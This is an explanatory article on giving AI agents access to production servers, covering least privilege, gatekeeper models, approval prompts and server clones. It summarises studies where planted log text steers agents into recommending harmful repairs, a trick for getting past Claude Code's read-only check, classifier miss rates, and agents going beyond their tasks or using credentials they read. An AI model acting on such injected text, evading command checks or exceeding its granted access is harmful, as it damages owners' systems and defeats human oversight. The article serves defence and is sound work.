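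These findings come from a larger comparison in which Li and colleagues looked for equivalents of 116 operating-system textbook mechanisms in current agents. They found 65 missing, mostly protections such as separation of privileges and limits on resources. Only 11 worked essentially as they do in an operating system. The paper's title refers metaphorically to Ring 0, the processor mode in which a kernel runs. The agents act with all the rights of the user who started them, not with the kernel's.

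The evidence for this count is uneven. The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms, and the experiments confirmed their analysis in 16, made it more precise in 7 and changed the verdict in 2. For 84 mechanisms, the verdict rests only on their reading of documentation and design. The experiments used one model and particular product versions, and the researchers did not measure how often attacks succeed. The shell result is more dependable, since anyone with the same versions can repeat it.

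### Least privilege, and what agents do with more

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies have to apply and many companies borrow from. Its control AC-6, least privilege, limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is a process acting on a user's behalf, so AC-6 already covers it. Extensions to AC-6 add regular reviews of who holds which privileges and prevent ordinary users from running privileged functions.

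Read-only access alone does not satisfy AC-6. An account that can read every file on web-3 but cannot change any of them still has more access than the agent needs, since nginx's logs, the disk usage and the state of one service are enough to explain the outage. The sample allowlist in Red Hat's instructions includes the general system log, the login log and the audit log, more than most single tasks need. Least privilege is awkward to apply to diagnosis because nobody knows at the start where the cause lies. An owner can begin with a short allowlist and let a person extend it when the agent reports that it was refused access.

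*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether capable models use broader rights with care. Its test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud machines, databases, email and files, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used simplified imitation tools. GrantBox resets the environment when an attack causes damage.

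A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, each needing 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones. Another step wrapped each malicious request in a plausible reason. The researchers then placed five randomly chosen malicious requests, one at a time, in the material that the agent met while working on each ordinary request. This gave 500 attack cases for each model in each of two modes. In the step-by-step mode, the agent chooses its next action after reading the last result. In the planning mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts. The share of attacks that succeeded was:

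| Model | Step by step | Planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The average over both modes was 84.8%. Planning helped three of the four models, presumably because it gave the agent a plan to follow that it had written before reading hostile text. Zhang and colleagues point out that a plan also makes it harder to deal with surprises, and server faults usually involve some. Especially in the planning mode, the models were more suspicious of requests to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure, and usually asked for confirmation when they noticed that the damage would be irreversible.

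These rates are high partly because every case contained an attack and Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested the models without any added defence. The rates therefore do not show how often an agent in ordinary use will be attacked. The paper also does not explain how they judged whether an attack had succeeded. The results do show that an owner cannot rely on these models to leave a dangerous tool unused when hostile text contains an instruction to use it.

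Removing the write tools would have blocked the attacks that destroy data, whatever the text said, but not all the others. Data theft made up 36% of the malicious requests and succeeded 86% to 95% of the time in the step-by-step mode. Theft requires a tool that reads something valuable and any way to send it out, such as email or a web request. An owner who connects a read-only server tool to an agent should also check the agent's other tools.

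### What an agent can read

In the thread *Giving Claude Code read-only access to my self-hosted install?*, the owner of a self-hosted Discourse forum asked whether a coding agent could safely have read-only access to it. The Discourse team replied that giving the agent an SSH user with read-only rights would prevent unauthorised changes, but the agent could still read private messages, hashed passwords, IP addresses and API keys. The team's own security policy does not allow language models to access production databases.

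The reply recommended a duplicate site with the same configuration and no sensitive data. But somebody has to keep the two configurations matching, and some faults only appear in production. The advice comes from people who know the software. They give no measurements, but the list of exposed data is easy to check on any similar server.

Logs contain more personal data than their names suggest. A login log records user names, network addresses and occasionally a password typed into the wrong field. Application logs may include whole requests with customers' details. If an outside company hosts the model, it receives all of this data, and a rollback can't undo that. Smith avoids this transfer by running the model on local hardware, though the agent's own records may still keep a copy.

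Exposing a credential is worse than exposing personal data in one respect, because whoever reads it may be able to change things elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. Read-only access to web-3 can turn into write access to the database behind it if the agent's account can open a configuration file containing the database password. The owner can remove the account's permission to read that file, since nginx's logs are usually enough to show that the database refused a connection.

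### Logs that outsiders write

An agent that reads logs may be reading text written by strangers. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on using agents to investigate intrusions, recommends that designers treat logs as untrusted input. Read-only access doesn't protect against malicious text in logs, because the harm comes from reading it.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) measured what an outsider can achieve in this way. AIOps means using AI in IT operations. The paper was first released as a preprint, and USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, has since accepted it. The attacker in their experiments had no account on the target system and did not know which agent or model ran there.

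The researchers used a public benchmark, AIOpsLab, with three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They tested two kinds of agent, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read logs, performance figures and records of requests, run shell commands and submit a solution. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, going back to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair five times on freshly installed machines.

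Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent's solution matched the repair the attacker wanted. A separate language model made the comparison, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 of 180 runs they checked by hand. On average, 90% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for the hotel service, where outsiders could write the least to the logs. The more advanced of the two agents ran on the stronger model, GPT-4.1, and 82.2% of the attacks on it still succeeded.

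The planted text offered the agent a false but plausible explanation of a fault, along with a repair, rather than giving it orders. An agent investigating a fault expects to find an explanation in the logs. When the team instead used ten well-known prompt-injection phrases in the setting that had been easiest to attack, none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and ignored it in 42.9%. Three detectors built to catch prompt injection consistently missed the false explanations.

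Both models are now old, and the stronger one resisted somewhat better, but newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. In GrantBox's step-by-step mode, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were more easily manipulated than DeepSeek-V3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the first two models' skill at following complex instructions. Neither study tested the models of late 2026.

A read-only agent cannot carry out the harmful repair, but it can recommend it to the administrator, and the 90% figure is based on what the agents proposed. Pasquini and colleagues chose repairs that look like common fixes, so that a person might accept them. In one run, the agent added the exact name and version of the web server to the false diagnosis, which made it more convincing. The experiments do not show how many administrators would have followed the advice. Smith's demonstration also ended with step-by-step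 instructions of this kind, for a person with root access to carry out.

The team also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before the agent goes into service, the tool sends a harmless marker through the application's public entry points and searches the logs for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model then prepares a template for each affected kind of log entry. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the text in those fields with a neutral label such as `User#12`. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors. The original log stays unchanged for people to read.

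AIOpsShield needed 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded, and they report that the agents solved ordinary faults about as well as before. But they did not redesign the attacks to get around the defence. They acknowledge that it may miss a field the preparation did not find, or log text with no regular structure. It also does not protect against hostile text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool's description.

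The preparation would be harder on many on-premise servers than in the benchmark, because it requires a list of every way outsiders can reach the software, which the owner of a hand-configured server may not have. An owner can get part of the benefit with a narrow tool. For example, the mediator could return the number of requests for each response code and hour instead of raw lines from the access log. The web server produces those values itself, so a visitor can still cause errors but can't add text explaining them.

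## Can a second model or a human catch a harmful command before it runs?

A second model that reads each command before it runs can stop many harmful ones, but results vary widely. In published tests, one model missed about 6% of attempts to steal data, and another missed every command whose harm was hidden inside the tool it started. People who approve commands one after another may catch very few. They do better when they have few decisions to make and can see what each command would change. Red Hat's guarded command execution combines model review and human approval with isolation on the server.

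### How guarded command execution works

Fixed read-only tools cannot make changes, but Red Hat points out that administrators often have to restart a service or adjust a configuration file to find the root cause of a fault. Guarded command execution allows such changes. According to RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution*, the feature is off until the owner sets `LINUX_MCP_TOOLSET` to `run_script` or `both`, and turning it on increases the risk from prompt injection.

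The agent submits a script with a plain-language description and a label marking it as read-only or not. A gatekeeper model checks that the script matches both. If it does, the agent calls another tool to run the script. Scripts that change the system also need a person's approval. The mediator then runs the script on the server, inside a sandbox where possible.

The gatekeeper is an ordinary chat model that the owner chooses. It is prompted to check whether the script matches its description, whether any read-only label is correct, and whether the script follows the policy, is written in a clear and expected way, and is malicious or creates a security hole. The model returns a status, such as `OK`, `POLICY` or `DANGEROUS`, with feedback that the agent can use to correct the script. The policy allows software only from repositories already configured on the server and forbids all other downloads.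 It is fixed in the code, so owners cannot yet add their own rules, such as one that protects a particular directory.

RHEL Lightspeed says the feature's security depends on choosing a suitable gatekeeper model. In May 2026, its documentation listed three tested models but showed only question marks for their scores. The software includes an evaluation suite, so an owner can test a model before relying on it. One of the three listed models runs on a workstation, which would keep the scripts on the premises.

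A person sees only the scripts that would change the system. If the gatekeeper accepts a false read-only label, nobody is asked to review the script, so a single error defeats both checks. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar flaw in Claude Code's check for read-only commands, which an attacker could get past by rewriting spaces as a shell variable and shortening the command's options.

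The approval prompt depends on the MCP client. If the client supports MCP Apps, an extension for showing a server's own interface in the chat, the mediator displays its own approval window. Otherwise, the agent calls a tool named `run_script_with_confirmation`, and the mediator relies on the client to prompt for approval, which the owner must set it to do every time. If someone selects "Always Allow", the script runs without anyone seeing it, and a client with no approval prompt would presumably run it too. An owner can test this by telling the agent to create an empty file in `/tmp` and checking that the prompt appears.

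The last protection is systemd-run, a Linux command that starts a program as a temporary service. The service manager can restrict what a service may do. For example, an administrator could run a disk check with almost the whole file system read-only and no network:

```
systemd-run --wait --pipe -p ProtectSystem=strict \
  -p PrivateNetwork=yes df -i /app1
```

If the mediator ran every supposedly read-only script this way, a mislabeled one would fail when it tried to write to a protected file, though it could still make the change through another service. RHEL Lightspeed calls its sandboxing "currently rudimentary", so an owner should test which restrictions a script actually gets. Repair scripts have to write somewhere, so isolation can only limit where they write.

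### Red Hat's example

Brian Smith demonstrated the feature for Red Hat on `/app1`, the file system that had run out of inodes. The predefined disk tool showed only that space was free, so the agent wrote a script that ran `df -i`, and the gatekeeper approved it. The output showed that all 12,583,104 inodes were in use. A second script counted the files in each top-level directory and found about 12.5 million in `/app1/source`.

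Smith did not know whether he could delete those files, and the application's owner was away. As a temporary fix, he asked the agent to use `xfs_growfs` to raise the share of space the file system may use for inodes by five percentage points. The agent read the command's manual page, found that the limit was 30%, and submitted a script to set it to 35%. This time the script was labeled as one that would change the system, so an approval window appeared. Smith clicked Allow, and the agent confirmed that inodes were free again.

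The approval click worked well here because Smith had already chosen the change, its size and the command, so he only had to check that the script matched his request. The demonstration doesn't show what happens when the agent proposes a repair the administrator hasn't thought of.

He also couldn't tell from the approval how long the fix would last. The increase from 30% to 35% makes room for about 2.1 million more files. If the application keeps creating files, it will fill that space too. Smith calls the change a workaround and recommends that the team find a permanent solution and apply it with Ansible.

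### What gatekeeper models miss

Anthropic has published figures for the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code's auto mode, which many people use. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. For the rest, it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier, and tool outputs because hostile text usually arrives in them.

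Red Hat's gatekeeper receives the agent's description of the script. The description helps a person who reads it later, but it may not help against an agent misled by hostile log text. In one attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the planted text recommended downgrading to a software version with a known flaw. A script that installs this version from a configured repository would match an honest description and comply with Red Hat's fixed policy, so the gatekeeper would have to recognise the flaw itself.

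The auto mode classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of dangerous actions, a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task. When a slower stage rechecked whatever the filter had blocked, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%, or about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the classifier missed 5.7%.

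In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A request to "fix web-3" similarly leaves it unclear whether the user has agreed to each command that follows.

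*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several approval systems on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With five systems that judge the text of commands, between 14.8% and 18.8% did. Anthropic's auto mode had the lowest rate, but the test used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure the product as sold.

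The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of their two projects the command also deletes the source code. Similarly, running `systemctl restart nginx` on a server is harmless when the configuration is valid, but takes the website down when the configuration contains an error.

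The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a container first and holds back the output. It gives an approver model a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and the credentials it read. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% of tasks. In a second test, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run, and paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin. Qwen3Guard, a safety model that judges only the text of the request and the command, blocked none of the dangerous commands. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it.

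Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the second test, ran each task once, and did not test against an attacker who knows how Caper works. Caper also can't undo effects outside the container. For example, a trial restart of nginx on a live server would disconnect visitors, and Caper couldn't reverse that.

### One harmful command in a thousand

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful commands are rare. If agents run 1,000 commands a day, one of them harmful, a check that misses 15% of harmful commands and flags 2% of harmless ones would raise about 20 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm.

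If an average of one in 1,000 daily commands is harmful, a reviewer that catches 85% of harmful commands misses one about every seven days (1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7). If it also flags 2% of the 999 harmless commands, it raises about 20 false alarms a day, so about one flag in 25 is real.

The same calculation with measured rates shows how much the checks differ. All the measured rates in the table except those for Anthropic's classifier come from Liu and colleagues, who tested 220 dangerous and 329 safe shell commands. Their own system, CARE, applies fixed rules and consults a model only in unclear cases. The general judge is an ordinary coding model instructed to judge commands. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are safety models from IBM and Meta.

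| Check | Harmful commands caught | Harmless commands flagged | Days between misses | Flags for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 85% | 2% | 6.7 | 25 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 83% | 0.4% | 5.9 | 6 |
| CARE | 76% | 0.9% | 4.2 | 13 |
| General judge | 67% | 11% | 3.1 | 168 |
| Granite Guardian | 82% | 46% | 5.6 | 558 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 1.2% | 1.7 | 32 |

These rates come from different collections of commands, so they can't be used to rank the products. Liu and colleagues, who were testing their own tool, warn that their balanced test doesn't reflect how rare dangerous commands are in practice. In Wu and colleagues' test, CARE reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm only from 19.7% to 15.0%, and from 71.6% to 69.6% when a tool concealed the harm.

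The result also depends heavily on how often agents attempt something harmful, which nobody has measured for server administration. If agents attempted a harmful command once every 30 days instead of once a day, the illustrative gatekeeper would miss one about every 200 days, but only about one in 700 of the commands it flagged would be harmful.

An agent that tries another command after a refusal gets another chance to run a harmful one. If the gatekeeper has an independent 15% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 39%. Anthropic limits this by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The agent must then ask the user, or the session ends if no user is present.

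Even when nobody has to review false alarms, they can keep an agent from finishing harmless tasks. Liu and colleagues gave a model 300 such tasks, with up to five attempts each. It solved 65% of them with no check on its commands, and 49% when Granite Guardian checked its commands and refused 529 of them. Owners will be tempted to switch off a checker that blocks ordinary work.

### Why people approve harmful commands

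Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these percentages alone do not prove that users were careless.

In an experiment for Anthropic, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they believed was a coding study, and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

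Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so an administrator approving a command on a production server may be more careful. The decline during a session matters more for server work, because an administrator approving every step of a long diagnosis is in a similar position.

The experiment also shows that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

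Sending only flagged commands to a person can be worse than having the mediator refuse them. In the illustration, the gatekeeper catches 0.85 harmful commands a day. If a person then approves flagged commands as readily as the testers did, about 0.73 of those 0.85 commands run each day, and a harmful command gets through on most days. The mediator should therefore refuse flagged commands by default and make an exception only when the administrator asks for one.

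Many prompts also contain too little information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes this point about the most common kind, which shows only the raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

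Better information helps, as Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps show that it contains the raw invoices. Each of four groups saw a different prompt:

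| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two rows might be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they saw far more harmful requests than an administrator would. They were also volunteers from social media, so experienced administrators might do better.

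A person can't check every command. At 39 seconds each, 1,000 commands would take almost eleven hours a day, while the 21 flagged commands in the illustration would take under 14 minutes.

### When approval works

People take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of the plan rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different design, but they show that users read plans. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode on.

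*Letting Claude Code Build the Servers* is an operator's account of managing about a dozen physical hosts and several dozen virtual machines with an agent. Each procedure starts with a trial run that changes nothing, followed by a list of the changes the real run would make. A human approves once, then the procedure runs for real and the result is checked. Adding a virtual machine takes ten steps, from choosing a host to setting up monitoring, but the operator reviews the changes only a couple of times.

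One operator says that a review before deployment caught an error that would have stopped a new load balancer from taking over when the old one failed. In another case, nobody noticed that the old and new systems had different connection requirements, and clients failed after the switch. This is one person's account, but it shows that a reviewer can catch a mistake visible in the proposed change and still miss a problem that doesn't appear in it.

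A good prompt puts the relevant facts in front of the reviewer. If an agent asked to delete the old logs on web-3 directly, the prompt might read:

```
Your request:  "web-3 has stopped serving pages. Find out why and fix it."
Server:        web-3 (production)
Effect:        deletes 412 files in /var/log/nginx (38 GB)
Undo:          only from the backup made at 02:00 today
```

The mediator should fill in these lines from its own records and measurements, because an agent that misunderstands the server will also describe the effect wrongly. The reviewer should be able to open the full script. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if any detail changes after the review, so the mediator should run exactly the text the reviewer approved.

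The timing of approvals also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirmation at intermediate steps cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment measured speed, not safety. For a server repair, an administrator could confirm the diagnosis before the agent designs a change, and then approve the change.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists safety-process bypasses among the risks that operators must carefully manage. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published this guidance for systems that control physical equipment, for example in power stations. But an approval step that people click through by habit has much the same effect as a bypass on an ordinary server.

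*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who have the expertise to judge the agent's output and do not benefit from approving it, and moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue. A small team may have only one administrator awake when web-3 fails at night, and that person wants the site back. The owner can let that administrator approve changes that are easy to reverse, such as a restart, and require a second person for deletions.

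## How does an agent work on a clone of a production server?

An agent with root access to a clone can run hundreds of commands there without asking for approval. A person makes only a few large decisions, most importantly whether to apply the resulting playbook. Fluid, an open-source tool for virtual machines on an organisation's own hardware, is an example of how the parts fit together. Many operations engineers object to the approach and would rather build a fresh test server from configuration files.

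### Fluid, now deer.sh

*Claude Code for Infrastructure*, a February 2026 post on the discussion site Hacker News by Fluid's developer, aspectrr, introduced the tool and mentioned virtual machines and Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. In replies, aspectrr explained that Fluid so far supported only virtual machines under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

The tool has since changed its name and narrowed its purpose. The package page *fluid-cli* (2026) still had the old name on 15 March, and *deer-cli* (2026) had the new one on 21 April. By June, the README of deer.sh called the tool an "AI Elasticsearch Engineer". Elasticsearch is a search engine that many organisations use to store logs, and it usually runs on several servers. Most of the method would work on any Linux virtual machine, but the tool is no longer aimed mainly at owners of ordinary web servers.

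The software is young, and neither package page lists a numbered release, so an owner who installs the latest version gets whatever the developer published last. The README describes two demonstrations, including one in which the user stops one of five Elasticsearch servers and the agent diagnoses the problem, but it includes no figures on how often the agent's repairs work.

### From the first login to the playbook

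Suppose web-3 is a virtual machine on a KVM host. The administrator runs `deer source prepare web-3`, which installs a restricted shell on web-3 and creates a user, `deer-readonly`, limited to that shell. The agent can then read logs and check services and disks. The tool checks each command against an allowlist on the administrator's machine, and the restricted shell checks it again on web-3.

The permitted commands include `curl`, which the agent uses to request Elasticsearch's health report. `curl` can also send Elasticsearch a request to delete data, so an owner should test that the restricted shell refuses `curl -X DELETE`.

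To try a change, the agent needs a clone, which it can request once the administrator has switched the tool to edit mode. A background program called the daemon, on the machine that hosts the clones, then does the following:

1. It connects to the KVM host with its own SSH key and copies web-3's disk. It does this through libvirt, the standard Linux software for managing virtual machines, or through Proxmox, a platform with the same purpose.
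2. It creates an overlay, a file that will hold the clone's changes, so that the copied disk stays as it was.
3. It starts a microVM, a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, on a network that has no route to production by default.
4. It installs any services that the test needs, such as Elasticsearch.
5. It issues the agent an SSH certificate for logging in to the clone as root.

In the February design, the control node had the KVM host create the clone. The daemon now fetches the disk, so clones can run on a different machine from the production servers. The daemon's machine holds a key for the KVM hosts, so it needs the same protection as a control node.

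With SSH certificates, the daemon doesn't have to install a key for every login. It holds a certificate authority key, which can sign other keys, and the clone trusts keys signed by it. The daemon signs the agent's public key together with an identity and an expiry time, and the clone accepts the resulting certificate. The certificates also forbid port forwarding, which could otherwise carry other network traffic through the SSH connection.

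Fluid's first certificates expired after 1 to 10 minutes, and deer.sh certificates last 30 minutes. A short lifetime limits what someone can do with a stolen certificate and its private key. SSH checks the expiry time only when a connection opens, so an agent's open session continues after the certificate expires, until somebody closes it or destroys the clone.

The agent's first attempt may fail and leave half-edited files behind. Fluid's February version let the agent save a snapshot of the clone and return to it. metachris.dev's *Safe Yolo Mode* (2026), a guide to running agents in libvirt virtual machines, has the commands for doing this by hand. For a clone of web-3 they would be:

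```
virsh snapshot-create-as web-3-clone --name "before-experiment"
virsh snapshot-revert web-3-clone --snapshotname "before-experiment"
```

Creating the snapshot takes about ten seconds. With deer.sh, the agent can also destroy the clone and ask for another. If the daemon still has the copied disk, it only needs to create a new overlay.

Once a repair works, the agent writes a playbook. For web-3, part of it might be:

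```yaml
- hosts: web-3
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: Keep 30 old nginx logs
      ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
        path: /etc/logrotate.d/nginx
        regexp: '^\s*rotate\s'
        line: '    rotate 30'
```

The line `become: true` makes Ansible run the task as root. The task changes one line in the settings of logrotate, the program that removes old logs.

A Hacker News commenter asked whether the agent makes every change through Ansible, or changes the clone directly and writes the playbook from memory afterwards. Nobody answered in the thread. The later README lists separate tools for running commands, editing files and creating playbooks, so the agent can evidently change the clone without Ansible. In that case the playbook is the agent's account of what it did and may leave out a step.

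The administrator reads the playbook and can apply it with one click.

### What needs approval on the way

Even work in a clone can affect other systems, so some steps need a person's permission. The rules changed between February and June:

| Step | Fluid in February 2026 | deer.sh in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a clone on a host short of memory or processors | Approval, or refusal | Not stated |
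| Reaching the internet from the clone | Approval | Approval for any connection out of the clone |
| Installing packages in the clone | Approval | The agent may install them, but downloading them needs network access |
| Applying the playbook to production | Approval | Approval |

The first row has two answers because aspectrr said in the same reply that, when the host lacks resources, the tool asks the user's permission and that it will not create the clone at all. An owner should try this on a test host before relying on either answer.

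The rule matters because clones use memory that other virtual machines may need. When a Linux host runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, and that process may be a production virtual machine. In the same reply, aspectrr said that creating the clone was the only action that could be destructive. Running the clones on a separate machine, as the new design allows, removes most of this risk.

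A package can run its own scripts as root during installation. This is fairly harmless in the clone, but the playbook may repeat the installation in production. The reviewer should therefore check where each package comes from, whatever the rules inside the clone are.

### Why a virtual machine and not a container

The main reason to use a virtual machine instead of a container for server repair is that containers share the host's kernel. Containers do start faster and use less memory, and some commenters on Hacker News asked why anyone would start a virtual machine for a simple application.

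Elasticsearch, for example, needs the kernel to allow each process a large number of memory mappings, and administrators raise this limit with the setting `vm.max_map_count`. Containers on one host share the setting, so an agent that changed it in a container would change it for everything else on that host. An agent without permission to change it could not test the repair. If the clone is a virtual machine, the change affects only the clone.

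The agent can also reboot a virtual machine. Some faults appear only at startup, such as when a service starts before the disk it needs is available, or when an administrator fixed something by hand and never saved the change. Restarting a container doesn't test any of this, because the host's kernel keeps running.

The other reason is root access, which gives an agent the best chance of exploiting a flaw in a shared kernel. Docker, whose main product is containers, gives agents administrator rights inside a microVM with a separate container engine. Daytona, which sells sandboxes for running AI-generated code, also moved from containers to microVMs. Both companies have products to sell, but their choice agrees with the technical argument.

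A sandbox is not isolated from anything its owner shares with it. In Docker's direct mode, the agent's changes to the shared working folder also appear on the host. A clone for server repair doesn't need a shared folder, since the agent can deliver its playbook as text.

A microVM may also run a different kernel from the server. The deer.sh project tests its microVMs with a kernel file supplied alongside the disk image, so the clone may start with that kernel instead of the one on the copied disk. An owner can compare `uname -r` in the clone and on web-3. If the versions differ, testing a kernel upgrade or a driver in the clone proves little about web-3.

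Each virtual machine also needs its own memory. metachris.dev gives one agent's machine 16 GB of memory and four processors. Ten such machines could use 160 GB, so memory can limit the number of clones before disk space does.

### How ten clones can share one disk

Making a full copy of a 100 GB disk for every attempt would soon fill the host's storage. Copy-on-write avoids this by storing only what each clone changes. All the clones share one base disk. When a clone writes, the hypervisor puts the new data in that clone's overlay, and the clone then reads that data from the overlay. The base disk doesn't change, so the write doesn't affect the other clones.

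An administrator can create an overlay with one command. It takes almost no time because the overlay begins nearly empty:

```
qemu-img create -f qcow2 -F qcow2 -b web-3-copy.qcow2 attempt-1.qcow2
```

If ten clones share a 100 GB disk and each changes 2 GB, the base takes 100 GB and the overlays take 20 GB, about 120 GB in total. The original and ten full copies would need 1,100 GB. In general, *n* clones of a disk of size *D*, each changing an amount *C*, need *D* + *nC* instead of (*n* + 1)*D*.

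The size of a clone's overlay depends on how much data the clone writes. Deleting 38 GB of old logs changes only a few file system records, so the overlay hardly grows. Reimporting a database rewrites a lot of data, so the clone saves less space.

The common overlay format, qcow2, stores changes in 64 KB pieces by default, so a program that changes 4 KB in each of many scattered places can use sixteen times as much space as the data it writes. In the worst case, 2 GB of changes could fill 32 GB. An owner should leave plenty of spare room for overlays and keep them on storage that production doesn't use.

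The calculation also assumes that the base stays unchanged. If a running server wrote to the disk beneath the overlays, the clones would read a mixture of old and new data and soon break. deer.sh avoids this by making its own copy of the server's disk. The total in the example is therefore 220 GB, including web-3's live disk.

Some storage systems can make a clone without a separate copy of the data. On ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, a clone is ready at once and shares its blocks with the original until they diverge, according to kldload. The live server can keep writing because ZFS puts new data elsewhere and keeps the old blocks for the clone.

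### Which server gets copied, and in what condition

The example in Fluid's first README cloned "ubuntu-base", a base image, rather than a live server. In March, *fluid-cli* included a component for read-only access to "golden" virtual machines, which are clean templates for creating others. Yet aspectrr had already described the clones as copies of production machines in February. A clone of a base image would not help with web-3 because it would lack that server's full disk and faulty log settings.

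The June README of deer.sh describes copying the disk of the source machine that the agent has investigated. Its list of paid features includes a limited credential for taking snapshots on production hosts. According to this documentation, the tool now supports clones of live servers.

Copying a disk while the server is using it mixes data from different times. At 1 Gbit/s, 100 GB takes at least 13 minutes to copy, and the server keeps writing during that time. If the copy starts at 02:00, its first part shows the disk as it was at 02:00 and its last part shows it as it was at 02:13, a combination that never existed on the disk.

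This hardly matters for nginx's logs, but it can corrupt the copy of a database. A database records each change in a log before it changes the table, so that it can finish or undo the change after a crash. If the copying program reads the log first and the table ten minutes later, the copy may contain a changed table without the log entry for that change. The cloned database may then fail to start, or start with wrong data, and an agent could spend its time repairing damage that exists only in the clone.

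There are several ways to copy a disk, and they differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | State of the copied disk | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the disk while the server writes to it | A mixture of different moments | Some extra disk load |
| Take a snapshot at one instant, then copy the snapshot | As after a power failure | Almost none |
| Pause writes briefly during the snapshot | Complete files, though a database may still need to recover | A short pause |
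| Shut the server down, then copy | Clean | Downtime |

metachris.dev shuts the virtual machine down before both snapshots and clones. That is sensible for a test machine, but few owners want to switch off a production server in order to repair it.

The middle two methods suit most live servers. File systems and databases can normally recover from a power failure, so a snapshot of a single instant is usually good enough. Pausing writes for a moment improves it further. With libvirt, an administrator could do this for web-3 as follows:

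```
virsh snapshot-create-as web-3 copying --disk-only --atomic --quiesce --no-metadata
virsh vol-download --pool default web-3.qcow2 web-3-copy.qcow2
virsh blockcommit web-3 vda --active --pivot
```

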